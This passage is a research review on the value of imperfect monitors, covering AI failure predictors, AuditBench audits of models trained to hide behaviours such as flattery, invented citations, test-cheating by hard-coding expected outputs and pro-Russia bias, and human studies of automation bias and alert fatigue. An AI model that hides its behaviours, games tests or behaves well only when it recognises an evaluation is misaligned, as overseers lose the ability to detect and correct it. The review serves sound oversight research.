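In one of the main tests, the robot failed 66 of 481 tasks, so there were more than six successes for every failure. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would be worth using in the main tests only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 2.0% to 3.3%. One real monitor, set to allow a false-alarm rate of about 5%, made each completed task more expensive than never intervening. The usual measures of accuracy and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts, but none of the 15 comparisons with never intervening favoured them. The result depends on the assumed costs, and a monitor that prevented injuries could be worth using even with many more false alarms.

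### Hard tasks and bad runs

Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that accurate failure predictors may be of so little use because many of them may detect that a task is hard, rather than that a particular attempt is going wrong.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks from the software project Django. An agent tried each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other only once. A hypothetical score ignores what the agent does and gives every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% chance. Of the 100 possible pairs of one failed and one successful attempt, the score ranks 81 correctly and one wrongly, and the other 18 are ties because both attempts are at the same task. Its AUROC is therefore 0.90 across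 the two tasks but only 0.5, which is chance level, within each task.

Real benchmarks have many more tasks, so nearly all the pairs compare runs from different tasks. In one collection of about 80,000 runs by coding agents, a score that used only each agent's failure rate on each task had an AUROC of 0.945. A predictor that read the first five turns of each run had an AUROC of 0.69 overall, but only 0.54 within tasks. Other early monitors scored about 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks. Prediction improved later in a run and was easier for weaker agents.

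The researchers then replayed recorded runs to see whether stopping some of them early would let an agent solve more tasks on a fixed budget. In their main test, a monitor would need a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, for early stopping to help. Adding a real monitor to a system that already chose tasks by difficulty did not significantly change the number of tasks solved.

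*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) found the same problem with seven recent models on 500 software issues. A score based only on how often other models failed on each issue had an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that read the agent's run had about 0.62. Reading the run added nothing measurable beyond the issue's difficulty and the model's general ability.

This confusion can lead to the wrong response. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy issues and 10% of hard ones, and half of all issues are hard. Nine out of ten failures are then on hard issues, where a second attempt succeeds only 10% of the time. An alarm that tracks difficulty flags these failures and misses those on easy issues, which a second attempt would fix 90% of the time.

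Neither study tested the monitor from *The Intervention Paradox*, but that monitor could have done little better than random interruptions because it tracked task difficulty. The problem matters less for a probe that detects requests about weapons, since it is meant to recognise the kind of request. It could matter a great deal for a monitor meant to catch sabotage. If the monitor had only learned which tasks offer opportunities for sabotage, it could score well on a mixed benchmark without being able to tell an honest run from a dishonest one.

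### Investigating models with hidden behaviours

Researchers have also tested tools for investigating models by comparing investigations with and without them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered users, some invented citations, and some subtly favoured Russia's interests. Further training made the models less likely to disclose these behaviours.

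An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and set-up. The table shows the results for chat alone and five of the tools.

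| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---:|
| Automated text completion | Has a second model write many passages for the investigated model to continue | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | Has the investigated model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | Makes the investigated model's answers start with chosen words | 51.6% |
| None (chat alone) | | 35.5% |
| Test summaries | Gives the agent summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
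| Honesty steering | Changes the model's activations to make its answers more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read activations, such as sparse autoencoders, helped on some of the easier models but did worse on average than chat alone on models with stronger training against confessing. The hardest models had this stronger training and had learned their behaviour from example conversations. On these, 9 of the 12 tools scored below chat alone, and the best scored only 2.1 points above it.

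Good's theorem implies that an extra tool would not, on average, leave an ideal investigator worse off. But this agent's effort was limited, so using a tool left less time for chatting, and the agent often read too much into the tool's output.

Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons why tools that reveal useful evidence may not help an agent. First, agents underuse them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without automation, the agent never tried it. Second, agents fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. In a model that cheated on programming tests by writing the expected results into its code, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competition problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. These two problems waste the tool's benefit, but they wouldn't make the agent perform much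 worse than it would with chat alone.

A monitor can be worse than no monitor if it distracts the agent using it. Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents that read the test summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Some models withheld information that might help users harm animals. The agent found this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with the summaries.

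The summaries did help with other behaviours. The agent identified models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. Sparse autoencoders also helped in one case, raising the number of runs in which the agent noticed a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. A developer who tested a tool only on cases like these would greatly overestimate how well it works.

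AuditBench is the clearest evidence so far that an investigation can go worse with a safety tool than without one. However, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a more capable one may be harder to distract. The researchers also planted each behaviour with narrow training, which can leave traces that are easier to find than the causes of naturally emerging behaviour.

### Predicting a model's decisions from explanations

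In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted much simpler behaviours so that they would know the exact reason for every decision. They trained 720 copies of a language model with 2 billion parameters to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each rule used one to four of ten listed facts, such as a car's colour and horsepower. They also trained some copies to explain their true rule and others to give a false explanation that named other facts. They did not train the rest to explain their answers.

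For each copy, a second language model received ten of the copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of an explanation method, and worked out a rule. A third model used that rule to predict the copy's other decisions. The table shows the share of correct predictions, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No training in explanation | Trained to explain truthfully | Trained to explain falsely |
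|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Relevance patching (a gradient method) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |

Gradient methods, which measure how much each fact affects the decision, added about 3 to 5 points when the copies gave no explanation or a false one. The other methods' scores mostly reflected which fact the copy was reading, whether or not the rule used it. Those methods gave no reliable benefit but did no clear harm.

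A true explanation from the copy itself helped more than any tool. A false one reduced accuracy from 75.0% to 73.1%, which is within the margin of error. The stronger evidence that false explanations were misleading is that rules based on them named the irrelevant facts 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

Planted rules may be a poor guide to ordinary behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked instead for surprising behaviour in models' answers to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a short piece of code that picks a random number, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The names of two inputs had apparently caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 answers after the researchers' system changed them from "max" and "min"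 to "a" and "b".

The researchers tested explanation methods on thousands of such edits. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the model's behaviour. In some tests it could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a tool that described the activations in words, or a tool that answered questions about them.

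None of the tools improved the predictions. In 1,294 cases involving Gemma-3-27B, adding a tool changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and no change was statistically significant. The tools affected individual predictions, but their helpful and misleading effects roughly cancelled out. Their output usually contained references to both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other.

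Karvonen and colleagues think similar tools did better in earlier tests because planted behaviours put something out of place in the activations, such as a topic nobody has mentioned. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so nothing stands out. Their own test is also artificial, because a developer who can run the model could make the edit and see what happens. Explanation methods matter most when no such check is possible, for example when a developer wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

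The researchers also tested the argument that imperfect explanations are useful for suggesting ideas. They used four published cases where the tool that describes activations in words had revealed the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two language models trained before the cases were published. For every case, both models named the cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. A developer could probably have found the cause in these four cases by asking a chatbot, but four cases are too few to show that explanation methods never produce new ideas.

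## Experiments on people with and without an automated aid

People, unlike AI agents, remember cases they have already worked on, so most experiments on people give an automated aid to one group and withhold it from another. The tasks usually come from aviation, baggage screening or medicine, not from monitoring AI systems. But like approximate safety monitors, the aids raise alarms, make mistakes and leave the decision to a person who could check the evidence directly.

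### The reliability crossover

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 comparisons between people with and without an imperfect aid. They estimated that an aid is worse than no aid if it is right less than about 70% of the time. In these studies, people could see all the information the aid used, and they knew it made mistakes.

Wickens and Dixon gave most comparisons a score of 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 otherwise. They then fitted a straight line to these scores against reliability, the share of all cases that the aid gets right. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. This method was rough because statistical significance depends on how many people a study tested as well as on the size of the aid's effect.

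A stricter analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) avoided this problem. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, measured the size of each effect, d, as the difference in average performance divided by the spread of the scores. They also dropped several studies that lacked a proper no-aid comparison, leaving 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line was

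d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65%. To see how far chance could move this crossover, they redrew the set of comparisons at random a million times. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

The interval is wide because aids of similar reliability had very different effects. An aid that was right 67% of the time helped people greatly in an artificial visual search (d of about 3), while one that was right 64% of the time made people worse at a task in a drone simulator (d between −0.4 and −0.8). People did worse with the aid in nine comparisons, all from two studies by the same research group. In all nine, the aid supported a side task done alongside a more important one. The other ten studies show no harm, so they give no crossover.

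Rein and colleagues also looked for links between an aid's benefit and its detection rate, false-alarm rate and precision, and found no reliable ones. Higher false-alarm rates seemed to go with worse results, but the trend reversed when the researchers removed four influential comparisons.

### Why 65% or 70% is not a general cut-off

A cut-off based on reliability is especially misleading when harmful cases are rare, because reliability counts every harmless case that the monitor leaves alone as correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 exchanges, the monitor was right 947 times, a reliability of about 95%, although three out of four of its alarms were false. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 980 times, so a useless monitor can score far above the crossover.

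A useful monitor can also score below it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 exchanges are harmful, and a monitor flags all 20 along with 40% of the harmless ones. It is right only 61% of the time, yet a reviewer can find every harmful exchange by reading the 412 flagged exchanges instead of all 1,000.

The measured reliability of the FAA's Conflict Probe depends heavily on what counts as a success. The tool warns air traffic controllers, up to 20 minutes ahead, that two aircraft may come too close together. Rein and colleagues calculated its reliability in two ways from the same warnings. It was above the whole confidence interval for the crossover when they counted the many pairs of aircraft that the tool correctly did not flag as successes, and below the whole interval when they did not count them.

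The crossover also depends on how well people do alone. An aid that is right 80% of the time is of little use to people who are right 95% of the time without it, but it could help people who are right only 60% of the time. A developer therefore can't decide whether to install a monitor by comparing its reliability with a fixed threshold of 65% or 70%.

### Relying on silence and complying with alarms

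People can depend on a monitor through compliance, which means responding to an alarm as if it were true, or through reliance, which means treating silence as a sign that all is well. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe explain how different errors damage compliance and reliance.

False alarms mainly weaken compliance. After answering many of them, people respond more slowly to the next alarm or ignore it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Misses mainly weaken reliance. After seeing a monitor miss something, people go back to watching the raw information themselves, which protects them from further misses but takes attention away from their other work.

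Wickens and Colcombe tested this trade-off with student pilots who had to keep a cursor on target while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, the alert caught 78% of the conflicts and raised false alarms on 29% of the other aircraft. In another, a lower threshold raised these rates to 91% and 47%. With the lower threshold, the pilots complied less with the alert but were more accurate and did better on the cursor task. The researchers concluded that designers are justified in accepting more false alarms to avoid misses.

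That conclusion may not hold for a monitor for rare harms. More than half of the aircraft in these experiments were on a collision course, so even with the lower threshold about 72% of the alerts were true. If only one case in 50 were harmful, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make about 4% of alerts true, and people would have far more reason to ignore them. The experiments also compared two thresholds without comparing either to having no alert.

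Rare harm also makes a monitor's silence seem more trustworthy than it is. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled experiments that recorded how often people accepted an aid's output without checking it. People accepted alarms unchecked more often when a larger share of alarms was true, and accepted silences unchecked more often when a larger share of silences was correct. They also checked other information less as the aid's output became more accurate.

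In the example of 1,000 exchanges, 99.6% of the monitor's silences are correct. If the monitor broke and never raised another alarm, 98% of its silences would still be correct. A reviewer who spot-checked 100 silent cases would find, on average, two harmful ones with the broken monitor and fewer than one with the working monitor, a difference too small to notice reliably. If people decide how much to check based on how often silence is correct, they will check very little in both cases.

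Some experiments with a no-aid group suggest that false alarms hurt performance more than misses do. One experiment in Rein and colleagues' collection included two aids, each right 60% of the time. The first caught every event but raised false alarms on 80% of harmless cases, and people did far worse with it than with no aid (d of about −2.3). The second raised no false alarms but caught only 20% of events. Its effects were −1.0 on one measure and 0.4 on another, neither statistically significant.

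False alarms may not always harm performance more than misses do. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, people screened simulated baggage either alone or with an aid that was right 95% of the time. The paper reports no evidence of such a difference, but the aid made so few errors of either kind that one would be harder to detect.

### Missed events in a flight simulator

Automation complacency means checking less carefully because an automated aid seems to be doing the checking. Automation bias means following an aid's wrong advice or missing events it fails to flag. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested whether an aid causes people to miss events they would otherwise notice.

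In a simple flight task, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that was meant to announce each of these events and tell them what to do. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could make mistakes. Of the 100 events in each session, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

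Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, although the instruments contradicted those instructions.

According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the students without an aid outperformed the others, but this is true only for the events on which the aid failed. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka gives the average number of correct responses in each group. The middle row of this table follows from those averages by subtraction.

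| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---:|---:|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed, so they did better overall. The unaided students scored so high on the 12 events partly because the researchers counted any response to an unannounced event as a success, even if the student pressed the wrong button.

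The aid gained 0.13 correct responses for each event on which it was right and lost 0.52 for each event on which it failed. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have become worse than no aid once it failed on about 20% of events. This puts the crossover for this task at about 80% reliability, well above the pooled estimates. Even the actual aid would have done more harm than good if the events on which it failed had mattered more than 1.8 times as much as the others. This is a realistic worry for safety, because the cases a monitor misses may include the most carefully disguised ones.

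The students with the aid underestimated it, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They checked the gauges less than the unaided students, but they did no better with the joystick and reported putting in as much effort. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map tended to miss more events.

Professional pilots also follow false alarms. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they could have checked five other signs of fire. The pilots later said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. That trial had no comparison group, but in a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper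 checklists.

### Cancers that the aid left unmarked

Experienced specialists may be less careful when an aid flags nothing. In a British trial, 50 professional mammogram readers examined 180 cases both with and without a computer aid that marks suspicious areas. The aid did not significantly change how many cancers they found or how many healthy women they recalled for further tests.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, then studied what happens when the aid fails more often. Their 60 new cases included 30 cancers, 20 of them deliberately chosen because the aid had failed to mark them correctly. Twenty readers from the trial examined these cases with the aid. They recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same cases without it.

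| Cancers | Number | Recalled with the aid | Recalled without the aid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All | 30 | 52% | 68% |

With the aid, readers did worse than the complacency condition allows. Even if they had recalled every cancer that the aid marked correctly, they would have needed to recall about 52% of the remaining cancers to match the readers without the aid. They recalled only about 39% of them.

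The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, which makes the evidence weaker than a randomised trial's. Twelve of the 20 readers with the aid were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The group with the aid also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, though neither difference was statistically significant. Readers with the aid may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, but that would not easily explain why the gap between the groups was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and 9 points for correctly marked ones.

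Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see, so Alberdi and colleagues removed six of them from the analysis after six experienced readers had reviewed the images. The readers with the aid still found fewer of the remaining cancers (61%) than the readers without it (73%).

The set of cases imitates a monitor whose detection rate has dropped without warning, as can happen to a probe after a model update. The readers had learned from the earlier trial that the aid rarely left a cancer unmarked. The researchers did not tell them that this had changed, and few seem to have noticed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the aid had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting.

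The absence of marks misled readers, likely for two reasons. They may have stopped searching sooner, or they may have noticed something suspicious but dismissed it because the aid had not marked it. The second mistake is harder to guard against because even a careful reader can make it. It also means that readers were using the aid to judge abnormalities, when its makers had designed it only to point them out.

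The results show that an aid with no measurable average effect can be associated with large losses on the cases it misses. A trial with few such cases would probably not reveal the problem. The results don't show how often such losses occur in routine screening, where cancers are much rarer and the aid misses a smaller share of them.

### Explanations shown to people

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an explanation helps people recognise a wrong prediction. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure in written cases that included chest X-rays. They saw some cases without help and others with a model's predictions. Some clinicians also saw a heat map that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction.

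The researchers made some of the predictions systematically wrong. One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Clinicians without a model were right 73.0% of the time.

| Predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

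Clinicians therefore did clearly worse with biased predictions than with no model. Explanations reduced the loss by about 2 points, which is within the margin of error, even though the heat maps could have shown that the model was using irrelevant parts of the image. This fits the laboratory finding that such maps can help confirm a suspected flaw but are poor at revealing an unsuspected one.

The experiment also gives a rough break-even point. Without explanations, a mixture of standard and biased predictions would be worse than no predictions if more than about one in five were biased. With explanations, the figure would be about one in three, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure that explanations raise it.

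A simpler and more transparent model might be easier to check than a heat map. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people, who predicted apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people could see exactly how it weighted these facts, while others saw only its prediction.

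People who could see how the simpler model worked were better at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow its good predictions more closely, and transparency made people worse at noticing and correcting its large errors. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them. The main comparison is between transparent and opaque models, so it shows that an explanation can make an aid less safe to use, but not that using the aid is worse than having none.

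Both experiments are evidence against the assumption that an explanation is harmless because people can ignore it. The clinical study is weaker evidence, since its explanations brought no reliable benefit or harm. The transparent price model made people worse at what an explanation is supposed to help with.

### Evidence that people usually do better with an aid

In the largest body of evidence with a no-aid comparison, people did better on average with an aid than without one. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

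People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on a scale similar to Cohen's d, a moderate to large gain, but worse by 0.23 than the better of the two working alone. This shortfall tended to be largest in tasks that involved making decisions, and the combination did better in tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

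Only the comparison with people alone has a no-monitor baseline, and it clearly favoured AI. If a monitor is more accurate than its human reviewers, letting them overrule it may lose some accuracy, but that doesn't mean the reviewers would have done better without it.

The average may still overstate how much cheap monitors help. An AI system that is more accurate than the people it helps will usually improve their results, but a cheap monitor may be less accurate than a careful reviewer. Many of the experiments also asked people to judge every case, so the absence of an alert could not lead them to skip one. And an average gain can hide losses on the cases where the aid fails, as it did in the flight simulator.

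Some aids that miss many events help people who have other work to do. The experiment in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* compared a group without alarms with four groups whose alarms tended to miss events. The alarms were correct 68.75% to 93.75% of the time, and all four groups did better at the monitoring task than the group without alarms.

However, people who used the least reliable alarm had to put more effort into dividing their attention, and their relative performance on another task declined. They seem to have protected themselves by continuing to check, as expected when misses make people rely less on an alarm. A study that measured only the monitoring task would have missed these effects.

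This counter-evidence is hard to reconcile with any claim that weak aids generally make people perform worse. In the experiments that found harm, people had another, more important task to do, the aid raised very many false alarms, or the results came only from cases where the aid was wrong. Outside these conditions, most studies found a benefit or no clear effect.

### People overseeing AI agents

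Recent experiments have tested how well people check the work of AI agents, which is closer to what a safety reviewer does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Automated checks, in effect a cheap monitor, then tested the code. The researchers told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

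Each participant had two tasks on which the agent's code was correct, two with a defect that the checks caught, and two with a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the defects that the checks caught, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost 11 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed the defect and less than 6 on the others.

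Confidence was therefore a poor sign of whether someone had checked the code properly. Programming skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Giving people a better view of an agent's work can also raise their confidence more than their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide whether a web-browsing agent had answered a question correctly. A new display listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. With this display, participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

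In an earlier test of three displays, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. This is false assurance, because a sensible plan is little evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly. Each of these tests had only 12 participants, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

Neither study had a group without an aid. Everyone in the programming experiment used the agent and saw the results of the checks, so it is unclear how many defects they would have found if they had not seen that the code passed. The web experiment compared different ways of displaying an agent's work, but did not test oversight without a display. The two studies show that people miss errors when automated evidence looks reassuring, but not that they would have missed fewer without that evidence.

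Over-reliance is also harder to measure with language models than with older aids. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a model's answer can be partly right, and that its fluent, confident wording can make errors hard to spot. A gauge either was or was not in the red zone, but a reviewer who accepts a mostly correct summary of an agent's work may have relied on it too much in one sentence and not at all in another.

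### Remedies for over-reliance

Training people about the errors they make with automated aids helps with wrong alarms more than with misses. In a second experiment with the flight task, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who all had the aid. Skitka gave one group the usual instructions, told another to verify the aid's output, and told a third to verify it and also taught them about the specific errors people make with such aids. The group with the usual instructions followed an average of 3.8 of the six wrong instructions from the aid, and the group taught about the errors followed 2.6. Telling students to verify the output had no significant effect.

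None of this training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid did not help with either kind of error, and neither did a second crew member who was also responsible for watching the instruments. A company that adds another reviewer to catch a monitor's misses should not assume that the two will check independently.

The difference makes sense because an alarm gives people something specific to verify. To catch a miss, they have to keep looking when nothing prompts them. General warnings seem too weak to keep them looking. The students knew that the aid could miss events, and the programmers knew that the checks were incomplete.

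Showing people an aid's known failures is more specific, but the examples need to include the kinds of failure that lead people into error. Before the British mammogram trial, readers saw examples of cases where the aid often places unhelpful marks. This may prepare them to dismiss false alarms, but it gives them no practice in finding unmarked cancers. Most of the errors in the follow-up experiment came from cancers that the aid had not marked correctly.

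Seeing one's own mistakes may help more. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed before giving them three more tasks. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because no group continued without feedback.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a silent defect immediately followed one where the checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The samples are small and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, the benefit of occasional training sessions would wear off quickly, and a company would need to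 keep exposing reviewers to failures during ordinary work.

Graded alarms, which indicate how likely the danger is, have brought little benefit so far. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall advantage in adding a "maybe" level to alerts that had only an "alarm" level. In their first experiment, the extra level sped up responses when the cursor task was easy but slowed them when it was hard. Schuler found that people who were told how often the aid was right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people who had to learn this from experience.

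Requiring people to make their own judgement before seeing the aid's suggestion is more demanding. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two related designs, one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion and one that made them ask for it. The experiment had 199 participants, including a group without AI. The three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the AI's suggestion and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

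The software probably has to enforce the requirement that people record a judgement before seeing the aid's output. The mammogram readers were told to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the aid's output, but they did not have to record a decision first, so the absence of marks could change their minds about something they had already noticed. A recorded judgement would at least make such changes visible.

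A judgement-first rule can only help with cases that reviewers open. In many AI monitoring systems, reviewers see only the flagged exchanges, so they never form a judgement about the ones the monitor misses. Companies that use such systems could apply the rule to a random sample of unflagged cases and mix in some that they know to be harmful. Reviewers would then have a reason to look carefully, and the company could measure how many of the known harmful cases they catch without a flag.

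## Studies of alarm systems in use: security teams and hospitals

Most experiments on automated aids last an hour or two, and participants see harmful cases far more often than they would at work. Security analysts and hospital staff answer alarms for years while handling other duties, and they only occasionally face a real emergency. Studies of these workplaces can detect effects that build up over months, such as alert fatigue, a slower or weaker response to alarms after many false ones.

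These studies usually lack a comparison group working without the alarm, because organisations rarely switch off an alarm they depend on. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed a new version of an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at four US health systems. They would have preferred to run the old and new versions silently side by side, but the hospitals needed the alarms to care for patients. Most researchers therefore compare a workplace before and after it adopted an alarm, or workplaces with and without one, and other differences between those periods or workplaces can distort the result.

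### What security analysts mean by a false positive

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raise alarms when nothing has happened, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alarms overwhelming. One lead analyst said in an interview that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them".

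The tools were wrong less often than that figure suggests. The researchers concluded that most of the 99% were what one analyst called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect but there is a legitimate reason for it. Analysts distinguished these from false alarms, where no security event has occurred. For example, a benign trigger may report that a computer runs an outdated version of Java when the company knows this and needs that version for an old system.

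The two problems have different remedies. A better detector raises fewer false alarms, but it will keep reporting the old Java version until someone gives it information about the company's systems. One analyst had a customer whose sales of a piece of furniture set off an alarm for database attacks, because the product's name was also a database command. The analyst could not turn the rule off, since it might also catch a real attack. A similar problem arises for language model monitors when a professional defender asks a question that an attacker might also ask.

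The interviews also suggest why so many doubtful alarms reach people. Some centres monitor other companies' networks for a fee, and their analysts pass on anything suspicious for fear of looking incompetent. Tools often give no reason for an alarm, and one analyst had little respect for such alarms. These are the opinions of a few people, mostly in Britain, whom the researchers recruited through professional contacts. The study did not measure how many attacks the analysts missed, or how well they would have done with fewer alarms.

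### Four years of alarms at one centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed records of 115.6 million network alarms from 2018 to 2022 at a US supercomputing centre with a security team of nine. The team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alarms a day, or roughly 2,700 to 15,000 per person, far more than anyone could read. From 2020, a router handled some of them automatically, for instance by blocking the sender's address.

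About 0.01% of the alarms were linked to successful attacks, at least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers. The system's precision is therefore about 0.01% if only successful attacks count as harmful, and at least 27% if failed attacks count too.

The number of alarms was also a poor guide to danger. In November 2021 an attacker got into a server through a badly configured database and downloaded three files to it within two minutes. The attack set off about 1,100 alarms, but nearly all of them came later, when the attacker used the server to scan other computers and try to log in to them. Four of the 11 successful attacks in those years could not be detected from network alarms alone.

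The study covers one research centre with an unusually open network, and its data exclude alarms from individual computers. It shows how heavy the alarm load can be and how much the alarms miss, but it has no period without alarms for comparison.

### How people ration their attention

Teams that cannot answer every alarm have to choose which ones to ignore. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey by the security company Vectra AI in which teams received an average of 4,484 alarms a day and could not deal with 67% of them. Vectra sells products meant to reduce this load, so it has a commercial interest in high figures.

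A widely cited review, *Alert fatigue in security operations centres* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), sorts possible remedies by whether software handles alarms itself (automation), gives analysts better information (augmentation) or shares decisions with them (collaboration). Conklin and colleagues, citing this review and the Oxford interviews, say that analysts learn to ignore whole classes of alarm that ordinary local activity explains. They consider this rational because such alarms are rarely real, but it can be disastrous when one is.

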